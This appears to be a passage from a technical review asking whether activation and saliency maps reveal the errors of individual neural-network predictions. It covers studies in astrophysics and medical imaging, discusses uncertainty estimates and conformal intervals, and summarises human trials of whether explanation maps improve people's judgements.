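Even a map that passes all these tests describes only one trained model. Another model may predict just as well from different evidence, as Golshan and Bayer saw when their lensing networks highlighted different regions of the same input. Both maps can be faithful even if only one matches the expected location, so the match describes that network rather than the prediction task.

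Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 classifiers, ranging from 7 million to 303 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. They trained each one three times and applied five explanation methods. In most comparisons, the smaller networks' maps agreed with the experts' outlines at least as well as the larger networks' maps did. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of their positive attribution fell inside the outlines.

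Such low scores can look worse than they are. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the outlined area covers on average only 1.4% of the image, so a map that spread its values evenly would also score close to zero. But the score would also be low if a network recognised a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. That network could be very accurate at the hospital that supplied the images but miss untreated patients, for whom the prediction matters most.

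Combining several networks is a common way to improve predictions, and it also changes what a map means. If an ensemble's prediction is the average of its $K$ members, then

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x_i}=\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\frac{\partial\hat y_m}{\partial x_i}$$

so the average of the members' signed gradients is exactly the gradient of the ensemble. It is a faithful map of the combined model even if it resembles none of the individual maps.

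As with SmoothGrad, this no longer holds if the software removes the signs before averaging. If a region raises one network's estimate by 3 years and lowers another's by 3, the signed contributions correctly average to 0, but the average is 1.5 with a ReLU on each map and 3 with absolute values. However, a signed average of 0 does not show that the two networks disagree. Showing the spread between the members' maps as well as their average would reveal this.

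## Whether maps track the errors of individual predictions

The direct way to test whether activation maps help users judge single predictions is to compare each input's map with the actual error of its prediction. For regression networks, researchers have mostly made this comparison loosely, often by looking at a few examples, and they disagree about whether the maps help.

### Bad masses blamed on bad maps

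de Andres, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Infer Galaxy Cluster Masses from Planck Compton—y*, claim a link. Their networks estimate the masses of galaxy clusters from images by the Planck satellite, which show how strongly a cluster's hot gas distorts the cosmic background radiation. For training and testing, they simulated 6,765 clusters, viewed each from 27 directions, and added Planck's blur and instrument noise.

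They published eight saliency maps from the simulations, four for clusters with accurate predicted masses and four for clusters with inaccurate ones. They suggested that "improper" saliency maps could explain two of the four inaccurate predictions, one for a light cluster and one for a pair of merging clusters. They attributed the other two, which were for the heaviest clusters, to a shortage of similar clusters in the training data.

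This is weak evidence because they judged the maps by eye, already knowing which predictions were wrong, and did not define "improper". If two of the eight maps look odd for reasons unrelated to the error, there is a 21% chance that both belong to the four bad predictions. A saliency map also can't cause an error, because it is computed after the network makes its prediction. At most, it can show that the network used the wrong pixels, and they blamed the map for only two of the four bad predictions.

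de Andres and colleagues had the data for a much better test. They measured how the saliency in their maps was distributed around the cluster's centre and found that most of it lay between 0.4 and 1.2 times a standard cluster radius. They reported only the median and spread over all the maps. The same measurement gives a number for each map, which they could have compared with the error of that prediction.

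In the planet-mass study, Zhang and colleagues also did not report whether disks with worse-looking maps had larger errors. They had errors for more than 1,000 simulated test images, even before they rotated and tilted them, but published activation maps for only one disk. They cautioned that not every map matched the gap in its disk as well as the published one did, and they recommended the maps as a tool for checking doubtful results. That advice assumes that estimates tend to be less accurate when their maps look worse.

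They did find that the errors depended on the planet's mass. The estimates scattered by a factor of about 1.3 for the heaviest planets, compared with 1.4 overall, and the network tended to overestimate the masses of light planets. Heavy planets also open wider gaps, which are easier to see on a coarse map. So even if clear maps went with accurate estimates, the reason could be that both are more common for heavy planets. In that case, a user could learn as much about the likely error from the predicted mass.

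### Attention on a burst of noise

The best evidence for a link comes from research on gravitational waves, the ripples in space that two merging black holes send out. Iwanaga, Matsuyama and Itoh (2025), in *Enhancing the reliability of machine learning for gravitational wave parameter estimation*, trained two networks on simulated spectrograms, images with time on one axis and frequency on the other. One network estimates the chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses, and the other estimates the effective spin, which describes how the black holes rotate relative to their orbit.

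Both networks are transformers, which cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Attention weights set how much each patch contributes, and Iwanaga and colleagues displayed the weights from the last mixing step as a 14 by 14 map. These maps don't use gradients, so the result may not apply to Grad-CAM or saliency maps, which are computed from gradients. The maps also leave out part of the calculation, because the networks predict from two summary vectors and the maps show the attention of only one.

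The researchers simulated one merger, modelled on the first that detectors ever recorded, and added a glitch, a short burst of detector noise, shortly before the black holes merged. The networks had seen no glitches in training. For each glitch strength, the researchers made 1,000 spectrograms with different random background noise:

| Peak of the glitch relative to the signal's peak | Chirp mass (solar masses) | Effective spin |
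|---|---|---|
| No glitch | 27.6 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 32.6 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 0.04 |

Iwanaga and colleagues also added up the attention at each moment. As the glitch got stronger, attention to it tended to increase in both networks, and the estimates moved further from their values without a glitch. The team concluded that attention maps might be able to separate reliable results from unreliable ones.

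They measured both quantities, which is an advance on judging maps by eye, but they compared only four conditions, for one merger and one type of glitch in one position. A stronger glitch could have increased both the attention and the error, even if the attention gave a user no further information. They could have checked this by testing whether, among the 1,000 spectrograms with the same glitch strength, those with more attention on the glitch had larger errors. The spin estimates also show that attention on a glitch need not mean a biased result, since the weakest glitch left the estimate at −0.09.

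Even so, the experiment shows how a map could be useful, because the attention map showed a problem that the stated uncertainty missed. Iwanaga and colleagues gave a 90% range for each estimate, and for the chirp mass this range was about 2 solar masses wide with or without a glitch. With the strongest glitch it ran from 32.0 to 34.0, whereas the network estimated 27.6 without one. The range covered only the scatter due to random background noise, so an error that affected all 1,000 spectrograms in the same way did not widen it.

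This is consistent with the mathematical result that, under certain conditions, no map can reveal the errors of an ideal predictor, because one of those conditions is that new inputs resemble the training data. A strong glitch is usually visible in the spectrogram itself, but the map adds some evidence of whether the network is responding to it. For large numbers of events, Iwanaga and colleagues suggest an automatic check that compares the time of peak attention with the merger time from the standard search.

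That check would probably miss a glitch on top of the merger, because attention caused by the glitch would still peak at the right time. Iwanaga and colleagues did not test this case, in which a user most needs a warning. They kept their glitches away from the merger because they expected the bias there to be too large to show a clear trend.

### Maps that failed to separate good predictions from bad

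Lin, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Cluster Masses from SDSS Multi-band Images with Transfer Learning*, reported that their mass estimates for galaxy clusters were not significantly more accurate when the activation map highlighted the cluster's centre. They made the estimates from ordinary telescope images in five colours and compared them with masses from X-rays or the background radiation for 1,515 clusters. The typical error was a factor of 1.7. The maps highlighted the centre in some colours but not others.

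They gave no counts, correlation or statistical test, so it is hard to know how large a difference they could have missed. The "true" masses were also estimates, which for 826 of the clusters came from faint X-ray measurements. Errors in these masses would obscure any link between the maps and the network's errors.

The maps may have been misleading too. Lin and colleagues calculated each feature's contribution with integrated gradients, then multiplied it by the corresponding feature map. If the reference is zero, this counts the strength of a feature twice. Suppose one feature has an average value of 2 and an average gradient of 1, and another has an average value of 1 and an average gradient of 2. Each contributes 2 to the output, but in the map the first gets an average weight of 4 and the second gets 2.

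The centre may have been the wrong region to check. A cluster's galaxies are spread over the whole image, and the older method, which in effect counts them, had a smaller typical error (a factor of about 1.6). A network that used all the galaxies would be using good evidence without highlighting the centre in particular. Failing to find a link is therefore informative only if the researchers chose the right region.

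Classification provides clearer counterexamples. *GWSkyNet-Multi* (Abbott, Buffaz and colleagues, 2021) uses three networks to sort gravitational-wave alerts into black hole mergers, mergers involving a neutron star, and glitches. Each network separates one class from the other two, and the networks classified 93.7% to 95.1% of 427 test alerts correctly. One input is a sky map that shows where the source probably lies. Abbott and colleagues expected the networks to do best when Grad-CAM highlighted the most probable region, and found this "generally correct".

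But the correct network gave one real black hole merger a score of 99.7% even though Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the probable region. Another alert was really a glitch, and the glitch network's map lay on the probable region, but the network gave it a score of only 16.9%, about half of what was needed to classify it as a glitch. The glitch network also highlighted improbable parts of the sky more than the other two networks did, yet it was the most accurate of the three. Abbott and colleagues concluded that the map alone is not a good indication of whether a classification is valid.

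They also judged these maps by eye, and did not say how many they inspected. Two counterexamples show that the rule has exceptions, but not how often it fails. It might fail here because a map of the sky image can't show whether the decision depended on the networks' other inputs, which are three more images, the estimated distance, a list of working detectors and two measures of how much the data look like a real signal.

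### Noise can affect both the map and the error

If a researcher measured a strong correlation between maps and errors, it could still come entirely from the signal-to-noise ratio. Noise enlarges errors and, as the experiments with noisy digits showed, can also degrade the map.

Instrument noise widened the spread of errors in the cluster study by de Andres and colleagues. The middle 68% of relative errors ranged from −12% to 7% without noise and from −20% to 11% with it.

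In *Exploring gravitational-wave detection and parameter inference using Deep Learning methods*, Álvares, Font and colleagues (2020) found that distance estimates were more accurate for signals with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They trained networks on three sets of 13,000 to 16,000 simulated black hole mergers, all with an SNR above 5. In gravitational-wave astronomy, the SNR usually describes the whole signal instead of a single pixel, so even a signal with an SNR of 5 can be hard to see in a spectrogram. Across all the validation signals, many of the estimated distances were far from the true values. The estimates were closer for signals with an SNR above 10, and closer still for those above 15. The researchers showed this in plots but didn't give average errors.

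Some of the improvement may instead come from having a narrower range of distances to choose from. Distant mergers produce weaker signals, so raising the SNR threshold removes most of them. A fair comparison would use mergers at similar distances.

In the same study, the researchers also estimated how sensitive the detectors were to the direction each signal came from. Above an SNR of 5, some estimates followed the true values, but a second group lay near 0.6 whatever the true value was. This group shrank at higher SNR thresholds. The network seems to have learned to output a typical value when the signal was too weak to determine the answer, much as the best predictor for a single noisy pixel stays close to the average.

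A made-up example shows how misleading the resulting correlation can be. Half of the images have a high SNR, an average error of 1, and an average of 80% of the map on the signal region. The other half have a low SNR, an average error of 3, and an average of 40% of the map on the signal region. Within each half, error and map share are unrelated. The standard deviation there is 1 for the errors and 10 percentage points for the map shares.

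Among images with the same SNR, the share of the map on the signal doesn't indicate which predictions are better, although its correlation with error over all the images is −0.63. If the map shares follow a bell curve, keeping only images with more than 60% of the map on the signal lowers the average error from 2 to 1.05. Keeping only the images with a high SNR lowers it to 1.

Such a map is useful only to someone who can't measure the noise more simply, for instance from the grain in an empty part of the image.

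### How to test the link properly

A sound test starts with inputs for which researchers know both the true value and the location of the signal. Simulations are the easiest source. The test then has the following steps:

1. Before looking at any errors, choose the map method, the layer, the treatment of signs and the signal region $R$. If this choice requires trying several options, use a separate set of inputs for it.
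2. For each test input, compute the share of the map that lies on the signal region,

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|M_i|}{\sum_i|M_i|}$$

where $M_i$ is the map's value at position $i$.

3. Sort the inputs into narrow bands of SNR. Within each band, calculate the rank correlation between $C$ and the absolute error $|\hat y-y|$.
4. Discard the 10%, 20% or 50% of inputs with the lowest $C$ and calculate the average error of the rest. Repeat this with inputs discarded at random, by low SNR and by high predicted uncertainty.

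$C$ depends partly on the size of the region. A nearby galaxy cluster fills more of the image than a distant one, so even a uniform map would have a larger share of its total on the nearby cluster. Dividing $C$ by the region's share of the image area corrects for this. If errors also depend on the target, as in the planet study, the bands should separate large and small predicted values as well.

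The test needs many inputs. If maps and errors are unrelated, chance alone typically produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt n$ in either direction across $n$ inputs, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and about 0.35 for eight. Detecting a weak link within each of several SNR bands takes several hundred inputs per band, which researchers who have simulated thousands can easily supply.

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a map has failed, because even a perfect indicator of reliability can't predict the random part of each error. In the earlier example with clean and grainy images, the error variance was 0.2 in one half and 0.8 in the other. If the errors are normally distributed, an indicator that gave the correct typical error for every image would have a correlation of only 0.39 with the actual absolute errors. The last step therefore compares maps with other indicators rather than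 with a perfect correlation.

The comparison with predicted uncertainty matters most in practice. A map score could pass the first three steps and still be redundant if the network's predicted uncertainty estimates the error more accurately.

### Networks that estimate their own errors

A mean-variance network returns two numbers for each target, a prediction $\hat y$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that estimates its typical error. Stoppa, Ruiz de Austri and colleagues (2023), in *AutoSourceID-FeatureExtractor*, use such a network to measure the brightness and position of stars in small images. For one target, its loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

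$$L=\frac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the first stops the network from avoiding this penalty by always claiming to be very uncertain. For an error of 4, the loss is 8 if $\sigma=1$, about 1.9 if $\sigma=4$, and about 3.0 if $\sigma=20$. If inputs of a certain kind have an average squared error of $E$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

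$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{E}{2\sigma^4}=0,\qquad\sigma^2=E$$

So the network can learn how large its errors usually are without anyone labelling inputs as reliable or unreliable.

Training both outputs together can leave some predictions inaccurate. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is $(\hat y-y)/\sigma^2$, so for an error of 4 it is 4 if $\sigma=1$ but only 0.25 if $\sigma=4$. If early predictions are poor for some inputs, training can raise $\sigma$ for them, and the smaller gradient then does little to correct the predictions. Stoppa and colleagues therefore trained the predictions alone before adding $\sigma$.

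They tested the result on about 600,000 simulated star images. They divided each error by its predicted $\sigma$ and calculated the standard deviation of the ratios, which should be 1. It was close to 1 at most SNR levels, though the network overestimated its uncertainty for the brightest stars, which were rare in training. This is good evidence that $\sigma$ follows the changes in error due to noise, but weaker evidence that it tracks differences in error among stars with the same SNR, because a network that gave them all the same $\sigma$ could also pass. Predicted uncertainty has to meet the same standard as maps, and discarding the least certain predictions within each SNR band would test this by showing whether the remaining errors are smaller.

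Another approach is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights. If each member gives a prediction $\hat y_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the combined variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\hat y_m$. Suppose three networks estimate ages of 40, 42 and 44, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The combined variance is $4+2.67$, where the 2.67 comes from the disagreement between the networks, so the combined standard deviation is 2.6 years.

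Stoppa and colleagues compared their network with an ensemble of three ordinary mean-variance networks. The ensemble was slightly overconfident at all SNR levels and took more computation. However, it was small, and they trained its members in the way they had found unstable, so larger or better-trained ensembles might do better.

Disagreement between networks can be informative even if they weren't designed as an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues applied three networks to a gap in the disk of a real star, AS 209, and got planet masses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.52 Jupiter masses (for a star like the Sun). For a gap around another star, GW Lup, the same networks gave 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05. The first two networks could choose only from five fixed masses, which explains some of the differences. Still, the fivefold range for AS 209 is a clearer sign of an unreliable prediction than an activation map highlighting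 the right gap would be.

Álvares and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to get a range of predictions from a single network. They passed each input through the network hundreds of times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and took the standard deviation of the outputs. They then compared the network's chirp masses for real mergers with the published ones. When light black holes were rare in the training data, the standard deviations were too small to cover the network's errors on such inputs. The published ranges for six of ten mergers lay outside the network's range of three standard deviations, but only one did after they added more light black holes to the training data.

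Mean-variance networks have this weakness too. Stoppa and colleagues applied a network they had trained on simulated stars to real images and compared its results with those of standard software. The two sets of results were statistically inconsistent, even allowing for their stated uncertainties. The difference disappeared when they trained a new network on the software's measurements of real images, but that shows only that the network can learn to imitate the software.

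The simplest estimate of uncertainty uses only the predicted value. De Andres and colleagues looked at the range of true masses for each predicted mass in their simulated test clusters. This accounts for errors that are larger for some masses than for others, but it gives two clusters with the same predicted mass the same uncertainty, even if one cluster's image is much noisier.

Predicted uncertainty can also help users interpret a map. In the dopamine study by Al and colleagues, the maps change sign at a fixed threshold, and each patient's uncertainty range shows whether the true value could easily be on the other side. If it could, the map's sign deserves little weight.

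### What conformal intervals promise

Conformal prediction turns any network's predictions into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. In the simplest version, researchers set aside, for example, 99 inputs with known answers that the network has not seen in training. They sort the network's absolute errors on these inputs and, for 90% intervals, take the 90th smallest, $q$. They then give every new prediction the interval $\hat y\pm q$.

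The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. The argument holds even if the errors aren't bell-shaped or the network is bad, though a bad network's intervals will be wide.

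However, the 90% is an average over all inputs and isn't guaranteed for any particular input or group of inputs. In the example with clean and grainy images, intervals of the same width for all images would contain the true value for about 99% of the clean images but only 81% of the grainy ones. A doctor or astronomer who assumed 90% for a grainy image would trust the interval too much.

Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing each error by the predicted $\sigma$ before sorting, then multiplying the threshold by the $\sigma$ of the new input. With an accurate $\sigma$, the intervals in the example become about ±0.74 for clean images and ±1.47 for grainy ones, and both reach 90% coverage. Researchers can also calibrate each band of SNR separately if they have enough inputs in each. Neither remedy helps if the new input comes from a different source, such as a new telescope, or is a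 spectrogram with a glitch, because the counting argument no longer applies.

Prediction intervals provide another test of activation maps. Researchers can turn the map score $C$ into an estimate of the typical error and use it in place of the predicted $\sigma$ when building the intervals. Both versions guarantee that the intervals contain the true value at the same overall rate, so the better indicator is the one that gives narrower intervals on average while keeping that rate even across inputs. If using $C$ alongside $\sigma$ doesn't make the intervals narrower, the map provides no useful information beyond $\sigma$ for these inputs.

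### Maps of uncertainty

Since $\sigma$ is an output, it can have its own map. Stoppa and colleagues drew SmoothGrad maps for one star. The map for its brightness highlighted the star, while the map for the uncertainty highlighted a wide area around it. This makes sense because background noise limits how precisely anyone can measure a star's brightness, and the empty sky is the best place to measure that noise.

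The second map shows what a good estimate of uncertainty should depend on, but a reader who expected every map to highlight the star would have rejected it. The example is more an illustration than a test, because it covers only one star and was judged by eye. The map also doesn't show that the value of $\sigma$ is right, just as a map of the brightness doesn't show that the brightness is right.

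The map itself can be uncertain too. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) measures this uncertainty for classifiers. The method finds the classes that the network could plausibly predict. For each one, it computes a map of why the network predicted its answer rather than that class. The variance of these maps at each pixel gives an uncertainty map. In a photograph that a network correctly classified as a bull mastiff, Grad-CAM highlighted the dog's face, and the uncertainty was highest around the highlighted area, especially at the snout.

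When Prabhushankar and AlRegib added noise to the photograph, the network misclassified it, and the map and its uncertainty both spread out and overlapped more. They report that such overlap is common for wrong predictions, based on two datasets, six networks and four explanation methods. The overlap is therefore a possible warning sign for classifiers, but noise may have caused both the overlap and the error, so it needs the same comparison at equal SNR.

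The method doesn't transfer directly to regression, which has no competing classes. The obvious substitute is to ask why the network predicted 42 instead of various other values $r$, using the squared difference $(\hat y-r)^2$. Like the prediction error in the cosmology study, this only multiplies the signed Grad-CAM map $M$ by a number, here $2(\hat y-r)$. For $r=30$, 40 and 50, that number is 24, 4 and −16. The variance at each position is then a constant times $M(i,j)^2$, so the uncertainty map always peaks where the original map is strongest, and the two would overlap completely whether or not the prediction was accurate.

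For regression, a useful reliability measure based on activation maps needs maps that differ in shape, such as those from the members of an ensemble or from repeated passes with dropout. The same ensemble or passes also produce a spread of predictions, which is simpler to calculate and already in the units of the target. The spread of the maps is worth computing as a measure of reliability only if it predicts errors better than the spread of the predictions does.

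## Trials of how people use the maps

Even a map that carried information about errors would help only if readers noticed that it looked odd and trusted the prediction less. Researchers often hope that people will do this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, participants receive heatmaps so that they can judge whether the AI's output relates to the appropriate part of the image. Trials of how people use such maps give little support to this hope.

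### Guessing ages from photographs

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran the most direct test with a regression network, reported in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* They recruited 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to guess ages from photographs of faces. They randomly assigned the participants to groups of about 83, and each person guessed about ten ages.

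One group had no help. Another saw a network's predicted age beside each photograph. Three more groups saw the same prediction with a map:

- **Good model:** integrated gradients from the network that made the prediction. These maps mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
- **Flawed model:** integrated gradients from a second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
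- **Random:** blobs near the edge of the photograph, unrelated to the face or to any network.

Chu and colleagues measured accuracy by the difference between each guess and the true age, and trust by the difference between the guess and the network's prediction. A smaller difference from the prediction means more trust. The table gives the results in years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns adjust for differences between participants and between photographs.

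| Group | Average error | Change in error compared with no help | Change in distance from the prediction compared with prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | −1.8 (−2.6 to −1.1) | – |
| Prediction, good model's map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −2.2 (−3.2 to −1.3) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Prediction, flawed model's map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | −1.9 (−2.7 to −1.2) | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
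| Prediction, random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | −1.6 (−2.5 to −0.9) | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

Seeing the network's prediction clearly made people more accurate. Adding a map of any kind did not significantly change their accuracy or trust. People shown the good maps had the lowest average error of the three map groups, but another group did just as well without a map, after the researchers introduced the network as a fallible teammate called Pat.

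Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the maps were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 for the good maps, 5.1 for the flawed ones and 4.7 for the random ones, even though the random maps did not highlight the face at all. Some people noticed the problem but carried on. One wrote that the model was poor at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

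That was a sensible decision in this trial because every prediction came from the good network. A faulty map therefore carried no information about the prediction beside it, and becoming suspicious would not have helped anyone. The odd maps barely changed people's behaviour, but the trial could not test whether suspicion would have protected them from a bad model.

### How much the null result can show

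Before the trial, Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year. They collected about 828, which they said gave them a 93% chance of detecting it. That figure is probably too high, because ten guesses by the same person are not independent. The published intervals for average error imply a chance closer to 70%. They also imply that adding the good maps could have reduced the error by as much as 1.2 years or increased it by 0.4. Since the prediction itself reduced the error by 1.8 years, the trial rules out a large benefit from the maps but not a moderate one.

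The same caution applies to trust. As hoped, people stayed slightly closer to the prediction with good maps and moved slightly further away with faulty ones, and the interval for random maps extends to 1.5 years. There is also a hint of an effect where it would matter most, among accurate guesses made beside inaccurate predictions. In these cases, people with random maps were 1.0 year further from the prediction than people without maps (0.1 to 2.4). This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers had selected these guesses by their accuracy, which the maps could have influenced.

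Guessing ages is an everyday task, and this may have made the maps less important. People can compare a predicted age with their own impression of the face, whereas few could do the same for a planet's mass. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this advantage. They showed 200 people irregular curves that a simulated classifier had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that only part of it overlapped the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants had to predict the classifier's answer for 20 more:

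| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions of the classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The fall from full overlap to 70% was significant (14.6 percentage points, interval 7.0 to 22.2), so map quality can matter when people have no other information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports that uninformative maps made people worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions. But people who use a regression network normally see its prediction, as they did in the age trial. They need to know whether it is right, and being able to predict the model's answer doesn't tell them that. Even with perfect maps, only 14 of 51 participants in Baer and colleagues' study could name the pattern the classifier used.

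Training people to read the maps might also help. Participants in the age trial had only a short guide, and those with good maps spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph, compared with 5.2 seconds for those who saw only the prediction. However, Chu and colleagues cite earlier research on another task in which such training did not improve people's performance when they could also see the predictions.

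General advice may be more useful than individual maps. Another group saw no predictions, but the researchers showed them example maps at the start and told them which parts of the face mattered most. Their error was 1.2 years lower than without help (0.4 to 2.0). For people who saw a good map with each photograph but no prediction, the improvement was only 0.5 years and not significant.

The maps also limit what the trial can show, because they used absolute values and participants could not tell whether a highlighted wrinkle had raised or lowered the predicted age. Signed maps with a stated reference age would have given them that information.

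The way software draws a map affects whether it looks right. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. Each person saw nine versions of a map with different display settings, all drawn as heatmaps, as contour lines or as plain masks that showed only the areas above a threshold. As the overlap between map and object increased, people accepted more versions, but the number rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, which favours the broad blobs of activation maps. A map may therefore look odd partly because of its display settings.

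### Checking the alignment of X-rays

In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) tested activation maps together with a measure of uncertainty. During some operations, software aligns an X-ray image with a three-dimensional scan so that surgeons can see where their instruments are. A misalignment can lead to an irreversible error, so someone has to check the result. The researchers trained a classifier to accept alignments with an average error below 2 millimetres and reject the rest, and it was right in 76% of cases.

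Five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 alignments in each of three conditions: alone, with the classifier's verdict, and with the verdict plus explanations. The explanations consisted of a Grad-CAM map and the result of conformal prediction, which here listed either one verdict, if the classifier was certain, or both, if it was not. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts of each kind, then weighted the results by how common each kind was in the full test set:

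| Condition | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People with the classifier's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and explanations | 68% |
| Classifier alone | 76% |

The gap between 71% and 68% means very little. If each person saw three alignments of each kind in each condition, the five participants together judged 15 correct rejections by the classifier per condition. Correct rejections make up 53.4% of the test set, so changing one of those 15 judgements would change the weighted accuracy by 3.6 points.

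As in the age trial, the model's output helped participants, but the explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. Participants did well when the classifier was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. The explanations helped modestly with some of these errors, but the study can't show whether the map or the conformal prediction was responsible.

The conformal prediction should have provided a useful warning. Its sets were meant to include the correct verdict in 90% of cases, and the classifier was wrong in 24%. If the sets met that 90% target on the test images, the classifier could have seemed certain of a wrong verdict in at most 10% of cases. The sets would then have listed both verdicts for more than half of its errors.

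The two studies differ on trust. Cho and colleagues' participants gave higher trust ratings when they had explanations, whereas the maps in the age trial had no significant effect on how closely people followed the predictions. Both results could be right, because people can feel more confident in a model without relying on it more.

### Clinicians estimating an age

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used both measures in a trial where nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations were more detailed than an activation map because they used heatmaps and boxes to show which parts of the image resembled parts of training images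 of known age.

The ten clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with explanations. The last improvement was not significant, with a 95% interval, calculated from the clinicians' individual changes, from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. All of them completed the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the gain. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to use its estimates unchanged.

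Explanations did not significantly change how far the clinicians moved towards the model's estimates or how much they said they trusted the model. Nicolson and colleagues define appropriate reliance as moving towards the model's estimate when it is better than one's own first estimate, and not doing so when it is worse. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant improvement.

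The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Two improved by 7.1 days with explanations, while two others got worse by more than 4 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. The clinicians were also not experts at judging fetal age by eye, since they normally determine it by measuring the head.

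People can rely heavily on an AI's prediction even without a map. In *Clinical application of artificial intelligence in longitudinal image analysis of bone age*, a junior rater estimated patients' bone age with an average error of 2.27 years alone and 0.49 years with AI. The AI's own error was also 0.49 years, so the rater seems to have largely adopted its estimates. This helped because the AI was accurate, but a rater who follows the AI this closely would also adopt its mistakes.

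### When an odd map should have been a warning

In the age trial, the odd maps accompanied a good model's predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of the opposite case, in which the maps correctly showed that a model was bad. In that trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using chest X-rays and an AI model's ratings for three diseases. Half also saw heatmaps. With a reasonably accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

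Some models were deliberately biased. One, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy. Although this was a classification task, it is a close test of whether users will catch a bad prediction from its map, because the users were professionals, the model was unreliable, and the highlighted areas were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis.

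Other evidence from clinicians is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found positive effects in 23 of the 34 that measured effects on decisions. But some of these effects may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one study that the review cites as positive, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant. In a test during normal emergency department work, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

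Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the two studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed them to discourage uncritical acceptance.

Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. More trust is useful only if people place it in reliable predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in a skin cancer classifier by 17.5% (13.7% to 21.6%). Clinicians also saw the classifier's confidence, but their average trust was almost the same when confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). Trust varied much more with agreement, averaging 7.55 when clinicians shared the classifier's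 diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not.
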